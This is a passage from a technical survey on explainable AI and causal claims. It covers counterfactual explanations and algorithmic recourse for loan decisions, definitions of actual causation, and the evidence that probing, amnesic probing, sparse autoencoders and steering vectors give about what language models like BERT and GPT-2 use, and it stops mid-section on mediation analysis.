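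In medicine, the evidence comes more from simulations and arguments than from counts. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* tested SHAP on simulated health records starting early in life. SHAP identified the right exposures when the route from exposure to disease was simple, but increasingly picked the wrong ones as routes became more complicated. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* argues that doctors find it hard not to read such explanations causally. They may then trust a model because its explanation agrees with what they already believe, or reject a good model because a feature has an unexpected sign, as age does in the hospital simulation.

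Some applied papers now warn against reading SHAP values causally. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on predicting live births after fertility treatment, says a high SHAP value for embryo quality or the woman's age is not evidence that changing that factor would change the chance of a birth. *Beyond Binary Cutoffs*, on diagnosing urinary stones, uses marginal averaging and mentions that people sometimes call it "do-calculus" SHAP, after Pearl's rules for reasoning about interventions. The name is defensible if the intervention is on the model's inputs, but a doctor could easily take it to mean an intervention on the patient.

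## A refused loan: counterfactual explanations and causes

An applicant who has just been refused a loan may have little use for a list of Shapley values. The bank could instead tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. Researchers call such a statement a counterfactual explanation. In 2014 David Martens and Foster Provost proposed one for a program that flagged websites with adult content. It listed words on the site that, if removed, would have stopped the program from flagging it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended the idea to tables of data and argued that people should get such an explanation for any automated decision about them. It could help them understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and the bank would not have to reveal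 how its model works.

### Finding the nearest successful application

Let x be the applicant's form, f the model and y′ the output the applicant wanted. Wachter and colleagues look for a changed form, x′, that gets this output and differs from x as little as possible. They treat this as an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the output moves away from the target, and the second measures the distance between the two forms. A computer searches for the best x′, then raises the weight λ and searches again, until the output is close enough to y′. Training a neural network involves a similar search, but it adjusts the model to fit the data, while this search keeps the model fixed and changes the data.

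For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for feature k and the median value. A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for the nearest change to each student's data that would have made the prediction average. One student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39 had a prediction slightly above average. Ordinary squared distance gave a change that lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam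 score. The distance above instead gave an exam score of 34 with the same grade average. Squared distance also produced impossible grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for other students.

For one black student, the explanation was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 in the exam instead of 28 and had been white. This shows that the network used race, but not how the student would have done if they had been white, because the search changed the entry for race without accounting for what else in the student's life would have been different.

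The name "counterfactual explanation" is therefore misleading. "If the form had said £45,000, the program would have approved it" is a true counterfactual about the program, and the bank can check it by running the program again. But "If you had earned £45,000, you would have been approved" is a claim about the applicant. Evaluating it with Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which the search for x′ does not use.

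Wachter and colleagues acknowledge making "naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another". They compare the model to a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. That person would not trust them if they had a different star sign, whether or not star signs affect honesty. Wachter and colleagues say they do without a causal model because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public, and because an applicant may only want to check the file for mistakes. The second reason is good, because correcting a wrongly recorded income changes only that entry, which is the change the explanation describes. But an applicant who wants to do better next time has to change something in the world.

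### From a changed form to advice

Algorithmic recourse is the study of what people can do to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example of a bank that grants a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 gets 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. If only one entry changes, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

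Suppose, however, that people in the applicant's position save 30 per cent of their salary. The causal model is then

balance ← 0.3 × salary + u

where u stands for everything else that affects the balance. For this applicant, u must be 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. A rise to $85,000 would bring the balance to 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000. The applicant needs a rise of $10,000 instead of $25,000, because each extra dollar of salary adds 1 point directly and 1.5 points through savings.

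The causal model adds a claim about the applicant's finances but no information about the bank's rule, and the advice is only as accurate as that claim. If a share s of any extra salary reaches the balance, the applicant needs a salary of 75,000 + 25,000 / (1 + 5s).

| Share of extra salary that reaches the balance | Salary needed | Result at $85,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $82,143 | approved |
| 30% | $85,000 | approved |
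| 10% | $91,667 | refused, 10,000 short |
| none | $100,000 | refused, 15,000 short |
| −10% | $125,000 | refused, 20,000 short |
| −20% | no salary is enough | refused, 25,000 short |

The share could be negative if the better-paid job is in a more expensive city and the applicant has to draw on savings to live there. The advice to earn $100,000 would then fail. That advice therefore assumes that the share is zero or more, although it seemed to involve no causal model. The bank can't simply estimate the share from its customer records, because customers with higher salaries may have larger balances for other reasons, such as being older or coming from richer families. The estimate would then be higher than the share a pay rise would produce.

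Karimi and colleagues assume that the causal model is fully known and that no hidden factor affects two of its variables at once. Under these assumptions they replace the search for the nearest form with a search for the cheapest set of actions A:

minimise cost(A), subject to h(x after A) ≠ h(x)

where h is the bank's decision and "x after A" includes all the consequences of the actions. They prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation is in general certain to lead to the form it describes only if the features that the person changes have no effect on other features. The balance in the example has none, so the advice to save $5,000 is sound. An applicant who got a salary of $100,000 would end up with a balance of $32,500 and more than enough points. To match the explanation's form exactly, with the balance still at $25,000, they would have to get rid of the extra $7,500.

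Ignoring the causal links makes the advice too demanding here, and in other cases it can make the advice useless. In another of their examples, farmers who want a better rice harvest can choose only where to put the field. A model might predict a better yield at a higher altitude with everything else the same, but the air cools by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, and the lower temperature could cancel the benefit.

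*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates two questions that a refused applicant might ask: why the loan was refused and how to change the outcome. Answering the second also answers the first, but not vice versa. Working out what an action would achieve shows which version of the application would have been approved.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, notes that even the correct advice can mislead. An applicant who hears that a salary of $85,000 is enough may conclude that savings don't matter and spend the extra $3,000, which lowers the total to 210,000, and the bank refuses again. The same can happen to people who expect to be approved. Someone with an income of $50,000 and an initial deposit of $25,000 has savings of $40,000 under the same causal model, and qualifies easily with 250,000 points. If the bank says that this income and deposit are sufficient, the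 customer may feel free to spend $20,000, which lowers the total to 150,000.

Beckers proposes adding the missing condition to the explanation, which should list the features to change, any that must keep their present values, and any to leave alone. For the refused applicant, the explanation would be that a salary of $85,000 is enough provided that savings keep building up as before. Leaving savings alone is different from holding them fixed, because the balance must be free to rise with the salary. Beckers proves that these distinctions make no difference if no feature affects any other, which may be why researchers who assume independent features have not needed them.

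### Two reasons for one refusal

The applicant may care more about what caused this refusal than about the next application. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a low income or a short credit history, and this applicant has both. Improving either one alone would not have changed the decision, because the other was enough for a refusal. By the courts' "but for" test, then, neither feature caused the refusal, even though the bank's program used no other features.

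Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of "actual causation" to deal with such cases. The best known come from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use the "modified" version, which Halpern set out in 2016. In it, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x is true and the outcome occurred.
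2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (which may be empty), such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been set to x′ while the variables in W were held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

Low income does not meet the second condition by itself, because the bank still refuses if we change the income and hold the credit history at its actual value. The same goes for the short history. Changing both leads to approval, so the cause is the pair, "low income and short history", and each feature is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, also let us hold some variables at values they did not have. If we hold the credit history at "long", changing the income changes the decision, so under those versions each feature counts as a cause on its own.

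Holding other variables fixed matters if the program runs its checks in order, although it seems to make no difference in the example so far. Suppose the program checks income first and looks at the credit history only if the income is high enough. It refuses the same people as before, but it never checks our applicant's credit history. If we hold that fact fixed and raise the income, no check fails and the bank approves the loan. Low income is now an actual cause by itself, and the short history is not part of one. Chockler and Halpern retell a well-known story with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, although Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

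The two programs give the same decision on every possible form, so we cannot tell them apart by changing the form. But the cause of this refusal differs between them. To say that low income alone was the cause, we therefore need evidence about the steps inside the program, as well as about its inputs and outputs.

Chockler and Halpern define explanations in terms of actual causes. A set of facts explains an outcome, relative to a range of possible cases, if it meets three conditions. The facts must guarantee the outcome in all those cases, at least one of them must be part of an actual cause whenever they and the outcome occur together, and none of them can be superfluous. Under the rule with no fixed order, "low income" is a complete explanation of the refusal, because it guarantees refusal for any applicant and is always part of a cause. "Short credit history" is a second explanation, although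 the two facts are parts of a single cause of the refusal.

They defend this result with the example of an election in which three people can vote and a candidate needs only one vote to win. Any one person's vote explains the victory. In 2021 Mothilal and colleagues used a definition that requires the explanation to contain a whole actual cause in every case. Under that definition, the only explanation is that all three voted for the candidate. The same problem arises with pictures. A program may recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Each of these seems a good explanation of the label, but the stricter definition accepts only the combination of all three.

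The definition needs care when one outcome is very common. Almost every brain scan in the general population is free of tumours, so a program will output "no tumour" for nearly any scan that contains a particular grey pixel. Changing that pixel along with some others can usually change the output to "tumour". If the conditions only have to hold with high probability, the single pixel might count as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern avoid this by considering only scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and by requiring probabilities very close to 1. A lender that refuses nearly everyone would have the same problem and have to say which applicants it is comparing.

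Beckers defines actual causes differently. A fact is a cause if it belongs to a minimal set of facts sufficient for the outcome, and if replacing it with some alternative would make the set insufficient. Low income is sufficient for refusal and a high income is not, so low income is a cause, and so is the short history.

| Test | Rule checks both features together | Program checks income first |
|---|---|---|
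| Change one feature, nothing else | neither is a cause | neither is a cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | the two together are the cause | low income is the cause |
| Beckers's definition | each is a cause | low income is the cause |
| Chockler and Halpern's definition of explanation | each is an explanation | low income is an explanation |

The disagreement in the middle column is mostly about words, since everyone agrees on what the program would do. It still matters to the applicant, because "Low income caused the refusal" is acceptable under Beckers's definition but would mislead someone who took it to mean that a higher income would have been enough to get the loan. A bank could avoid this by saying that each feature was sufficient for refusal and that both would have to change.

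Beckers has a practical reason for preferring a definition that can find causes where no single change would alter the outcome. Under the earlier loan rule, the bank would approve a customer with an income of $250,000 and savings of $125,000 even if their income were different, because their initial deposit of $50,000 is enough. But an income of $250,000 guarantees approval even with no savings, and an income of $200,000 does not. Knowing this is useful to someone who is thinking of changing jobs and spending their savings.

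The issue also matters for judging discrimination. Beckers describes a hiring process that needs the consent of two people. In effect, one rejects every candidate with a protected characteristic, and the other rejects every candidate without it. Nobody is hired, so changing the characteristic never changes the result, and the process would pass a fairness test that checks only for such a change. By Beckers's definition, however, the characteristic is a cause of each rejection.

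### What the nearest form leaves out

For the applicant with two grounds for refusal, Wachter and colleagues' method works quite well. The nearest successful form has both a higher income and a longer history, so the explanation mentions both. More generally, a counterfactual explanation contains some true causal information about the model. On the philosopher James Woodward's influential account, one variable directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while all other variables stay fixed. Changing some entries on a form and leaving the rest alone is such an intervention. If several entries have to change at once, we can treat them together as one variable, and that variable is a cause of the decision. An exact solution also has no unnecessary changes, because undoing one would give a nearer successful form.

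However, the explanation may not mention all the causes. In the salary example, a change in either salary or balance would have been enough, but the nearest form changes only one of them. Which one depends on the distance measure. Suppose salaries typically vary by $20,000 and balances by $10,000. Then the rise in salary has a distance of 1.25, the rise in balance has a distance of 0.5, and the explanation mentions only the balance. If balances typically vary by only $2,000, the rise in balance has a distance of 2.5 and the explanation mentions only the salary.

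A dishonest bank whose model uses race could exploit this by choosing a measure that treats any change of race as enormous, so that some other successful form is always nearer. A well-meaning bank might get the same result by excluding race and age from its explanations because applicants can't change them. Wachter and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They write that if an explanation changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They suggest giving people several different explanations.

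This helps, but it still doesn't guarantee a full list. To get one, the bank would have to ignore distance and check whether any change to each feature, or to each combination of features, would reverse the decision. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations. The bank could put the results in a searchable database, where an applicant who suspects that their age counted against them could check. An applicant who only wants to know what to do next is better served by a few realistic options and a causal model of their own circumstances.

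### Two fields, one word

Statisticians and economists also use the word "counterfactual", for what would have happened to people under a different treatment. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares this use with the one in explainable AI, and defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. A researcher studying a treatment's effect chooses the "if" part in advance, for instance that a patient did not take a drug, and estimates the "then" part. Someone building a counterfactual explanation starts from the "then" part, an approved loan, and searches for an "if" part that would produce it.

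The two fields therefore face different difficulties. Statisticians never see both outcomes for one patient, so they usually estimate averages over groups and rely on assumptions about how the data arose. They judge an estimate by its margin of error and by whether it holds under different assumptions. The bank can run its model on any form and see the result. Its explanations concern one person at a time, and researchers judge them by whether the changes they propose are few, small and realistic. None of these criteria measures whether the changes would affect the real outcome.

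Shmueli and colleagues list the relationship in explainable AI as "correlation", in contrast to the causal relationships that statisticians study. That word is right for the link between an applicant's features and whether they repay, which the model learned from past associations. It fits less well for the link between the form and the decision, and they write that the explanation describes what causes the model to make a certain prediction.

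### How lay readers understand the explanations

Experiments can test whether people distinguish a causal claim about the model from one about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a person's salary. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary, and a few, such as owning an office plant, seem irrelevant.

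Tešić and Hahn randomly divided the participants into three groups. The control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. The second group of 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group of 32 also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then used scales from 0 to 100 to say whether people with the factor would tend to have higher salaries, how confident they were of this, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of increasing his salary. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendation to measure causal belief.

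People who had read the explanations gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The prediction alone had no detectable effect on recommendations (p = 0.74). It did raise participants' opinion of how well the factors predict salary, but adding the explanations did not significantly change that opinion further (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have changed people's beliefs about what would raise a salary without much changing their beliefs about what predicts it. The effect on recommendations was clear for the seven less plausible factors as a group. It was not significant for education or for working in the public or private sector, perhaps because participants already rated these highly.

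The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report an effect size of η² = 0.03, meaning that participants' group accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in their answers, and they describe the experiment as underpowered. The usual formula gives this figure if all 837 recommendations, nine from each participant, are treated as independent. But answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

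A second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants and tested the effect of warning half of them that correlation is not causation. In the AI groups, the warning began "AI systems learn correlations in data". For those who received explanations, it added that the explanations described correlations and did not show what causes higher salaries. Each of the six groups had 44 to 46 participants.

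Without the note, the explanations again led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone. This time the prediction also had some effect by itself (p = 0.02). People who read the explanations with the note gave significantly weaker recommendations than those who read them without it (p = 0.01), and did not differ significantly from people who saw only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn rightly say that the note "attenuated" the effect, since groups of about 45 are too small to show that no effect remained. Tešić and Hahn report no effect size for this experiment in the article itself.

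The experiments don't show how much of the effect is due to the counterfactual form. The explanations also gave people new information, that each factor could reverse the prediction by itself, and no group got this information in a non-counterfactual form, such as "the system gives higher predictions for people with office plants". All the explanations were invented, each changed a single factor, and the participants had no decision of their own at stake. A refused applicant has a stronger reason than Tom's friends to read an explanation as advice, and may know less about credit scoring than most people know about salaries. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar subjects, but they did not test this.

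## Reading a concept from a language model and showing that the model uses it

A claim that a model represents a concept, such as low income or the difference between nouns and verbs, needs evidence from the model's activations. Much of the research on such claims is about grammar in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in hidden words in ordinary text. Nobody taught it grammar, but recognizing that "the dog ___ loudly" needs a verb makes the gap easier to fill.

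### Training a probe

To test whether BERT's activations contain a word's part of speech, researchers start with sentences in which linguists have labelled every word. They run the sentences through BERT and record the activations h for each word, a list of 768 numbers. Then they train a probe on these lists. A linear probe computes a score for each label k,

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, w_k and b_k, and leaves BERT as it was. Finally, the researchers test the probe on words from outside the training set.

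In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes of this kind for six linguistic properties. The probe for part of speech chose among 12 labels and was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for always guessing the most common label. A simple formula can therefore recover the part of speech from the activations, which is evidence of association.

"BERT encodes parts of speech" suggests that BERT's later steps use the part of speech to choose words. The probe cannot show this because the researcher added its weights. BERT's later steps have different weights and may not use the numbers that the probe relies on. For example, if a model has two activations and outputs the first, a probe can read a property perfectly from the second even though the second never affects the output.

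### Properties that the task never needed

This happens in real networks too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and another group on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. Then they probed both groups of networks for tense, using new sentences in the past and the present.

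In one typical design, the probe identified tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy on the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.9 per cent on the other network. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Results were similar for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63 per cent, and the two networks still showed almost no difference.

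They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still predict whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, perhaps because these have less room for irrelevant information.

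### Removing what the probe finds

To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the model. Elazar and colleagues remove the property from BERT's activations and test whether BERT gets worse at predicting words. Their method, called amnesic probing, has four steps.

The first is to train an ordinary probe. If the probe does no better than guessing, there is nothing to remove. The second is to erase the direction that the probe uses. For a direction w of length 1, the edited activations are

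h′ = h − (w · h) w

Now w · h′ is zero for every word, so the probe can no longer tell words apart. Another probe can usually still find the property along a different direction. The procedure trains a new probe on h′, erases its directions as well, and repeats this until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. In the third step, BERT predicts words from the edited activations.

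The fourth step has two controls. Erasing anything from the activations may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also erase an equal number of random directions. If this does as much damage, they conclude there is no evidence that BERT uses the property. In the other control, they give the edited model the correct labels for the property and retrain its final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

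The table shows the results of editing BERT's last layer. All figures are percentages except the number of directions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
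| Part of speech (45 labels) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest positive result is for part of speech. Removing the 12-label version lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by 4. The errors were also consistent with losing part-of-speech information. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

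The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's representation, leaving very little information, and removing random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. When the word was hidden, accuracy fell to 4.7 per cent with either kind of removal, so by Elazar and colleagues' rule that version gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

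They conclude that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task (p = 0.87). Across the six properties in the table, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction is −0.09, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the loss was larger whenever more directions were removed. If we subtract the loss from removing random directions, the correlation rises to about 0.6, which could still easily be chance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion, because probes read them with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy but BERT predicted words slightly better without them.

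Even this result holds only for the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, with the word hidden, the losses were largest in the middle of the network. BERT may use the boundaries there but no longer need them at the end. Later layers can also restore a property removed from an earlier one. When parts of speech were removed from any of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers did only 6 to 13 points worse than usual. A claim that a model uses a property should therefore specify the layer.

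### A more precise removal

Five years later, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. It compared the original removal method with two others that need only one direction for each label. Mean projection erases the direction that runs from the average activations of one label to the average of all the others. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes everything a linear probe could use. The table gives BERT's accuracy after the property is removed, followed by its accuracy after random removal.

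| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal now did more damage than removing the property in two of three cases. The repeat needed more rounds of removal than the first study, so it left even less of the activations. The other methods passed the control for all three properties, with much smaller losses. Removing grammatical relations caused a loss of 7 to 15 points instead of 85 or more. These results strengthen the claim that BERT uses these properties, but most of the damage in the first study probably came from losing other information.

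These methods erase what a linear probe can find, rather than the abstract property itself. What they erase may include things that merely accompany the property, such as a word's position in the sentence, and they may miss information in a more complicated form. Elazar and colleagues call their edited activations "counterfactuals". BERT gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so rerunning a sentence with h′ shows what BERT would have predicted with those activations, but not that BERT would have had those activations if it had never learned about parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues advise caution about causal interpretations for this reason.

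### Features from sparse autoencoders

A researcher can only train a probe for a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without labels. They became popular because single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, known as a dictionary. The items are also called features, but these are directions in the activations, not inputs like those on a loan form. The autoencoder first computes how strongly each feature is present, z, and then rebuilds the activations:

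z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions keeps only the largest values. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the number or size of the active features. Neither term refers to human concepts or to what the language model does with the activations afterwards. Finding a feature that is active on text about chemistry is therefore a discovery about the activations, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

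Different dictionaries can also rebuild the activations equally well. Joshi and colleagues point out that without the penalty, we could mix the features in any reversible way and have the decoder undo the mixing, and the error would be the same. The penalty excludes most such mixtures but may still be lowest for the wrong dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the nine-feature dictionary, even though the network has no feature for "blue square".

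Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. They also checked which features of a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one. They counted a feature as missing if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By this test, a dictionary with 768 features lacked 657 of the 1,536 in a larger one, or 43 per cent. Adding the missing features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, so they carried new information.

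Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, put the missing share at about one third. A researcher can switch off a feature and measure the effect on the output, and the result is true whichever dictionary the feature came from. Lin and Liu therefore go too far when they argue that attributing causal behaviour to individual features is unjustified if there is no single correct dictionary. The findings do undermine the claim that the feature is one of the model's own basic units, since a dictionary of another size might have divided the activations differently.

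Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting values. On Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of their features. Smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94 per cent of features between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size.

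In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to see which features reappear across runs. Most reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to details of spelling or punctuation. Removing stable features made GPT-2's predictions considerably worse, but removing four times as many unstable ones had little effect. The unstable features still covered much the same region of the activations in each run, but the autoencoders divided it up differently. Whether a feature is stable therefore matters for claims about it, and researchers can check this by training several autoencoders.

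### Descriptions of features in networks that have learned nothing

Because a dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model describe them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict which words in new passages activate the feature. The feature's automatic-interpretation score measures how accurate these predictions are.

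*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares these scores for Pythia, a family of language models, and for copies with random numbers in place of the trained weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. The copies had learned nothing from text, so their features could not be part of a learned method for predicting words.

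The descriptions of these features may still be correct. One feature from a network with random weights was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". A random network can preserve information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. The score measures whether the description predicts when the feature is active, which is again an association. Using another measure, Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers were active on a wider range of words in the trained models than in the random copies, where they were mostly active on one or a few. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find learned concepts in trained models, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

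More recent work returns to single neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. Its neurons had an average automatic-interpretation score of 0.866, where guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667, and an ordinary model that predicted text as well as the sparse one scored 0.605. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so researchers can intervene on one without first choosing a dictionary, as they must with autoencoder features. But the scores only show that these neurons are easier to describe. To show what a neuron does for the model, a researcher would have to switch it off or change its value.

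### Steering

Some researchers change the activations by adding a direction instead of removing one. To make a language model write more cheerfully, for example, a researcher can average its activations over favourable reviews, subtract the average over unfavourable ones, and add the resulting direction v to the activations while the model writes:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets how much of v the researcher adds. If larger values of α produce more cheerful text, the researcher has second-rung evidence that adding v changes the output. According to Joshi and colleagues, this evidence shows that v can be used to control the model, but not that the model represents sentiment along v or normally uses v to produce cheerful text.

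Suppose a model has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and its output is h₁ + h₂, where a higher number means more cheerful text. On ordinary text, h₁ carries the sentiment and h₂ is always zero. Adding 5 to h₂ makes the output just as cheerful as adding 5 to h₁, although the model doesn't use h₂ on ordinary text. Adding (10, −5) to the activations has the same effect, as does any other pair of numbers that sums to 5. We therefore can't tell from the output which of these directions, if any, the model uses.

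*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked reliably in two models and for five traits, but that very different directions had the same effect on behaviour. The paper concludes that behaviour alone does not justify saying that a steering direction represents a particular concept. It covers only the models' middle layers, and leaves open whether additional constraints, such as sparsity, could single out one direction.

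A better test checks whether the direction affects the output when nobody is steering the model. In the example, erasing h₂ changes nothing on ordinary text, while erasing h₁ makes the output the same for favourable and unfavourable reviews. Researchers can also use activation patching, copying the value along the direction from a run on a favourable review into a run on an unfavourable one. Copying h₂ has no effect because it is zero in both runs, while copying h₁ makes the output cheerful. Joshi and colleagues would also want evidence that the direction works on new kinds of text and doesn't affect other concepts. Ideally, researchers would have a causal model of the computation that correctly predicts what happens when they combine this intervention with others.

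### "Encodes" as a convention

Some of the dispute is about wording, because researchers who write that a model "encodes" a property may mean only that a probe can read it. Joshi and colleagues, who counted how often such verbs go beyond the evidence, concede that the wording may reflect a convention in the field. Critics of probing also follow this convention. Ravichander and colleagues write that models can "encode linguistic properties even if they are not needed for the task", which would make little sense if "encode" implied use. Elazar and colleagues likewise distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses.

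The defence works for a paper that keeps to this meaning throughout. But Ravichander and colleagues cite several studies that used probes to find out what information models rely on, which requires more than the weaker meaning. The weaker meaning can also make the claim nearly empty. A layer's activations cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence itself does, so with a powerful enough probe, the plain text encodes parts of speech at least as well as BERT. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. This is often the right measure if another program will take the activations as input, because that program can use whatever it can read from them, whether or not the original model did.

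## Where a fact is stored: causal tracing and model editing

A language model that reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" will usually continue with "Seattle". Researchers often say that the model "stores" this fact in its middle layers. "Stores" is stronger than "encodes" because it suggests that the fact has a location and that changing the fact requires changing the model there. The main evidence comes from activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. These experiments are sound, but they support a narrower conclusion than "stores" suggests.

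### Direct and indirect effects

The method borrows from mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. Let x mean taking the drug and x* not taking it, and let Z be the amount of aspirin and Y the patient's recovery. Pearl defines three quantities:

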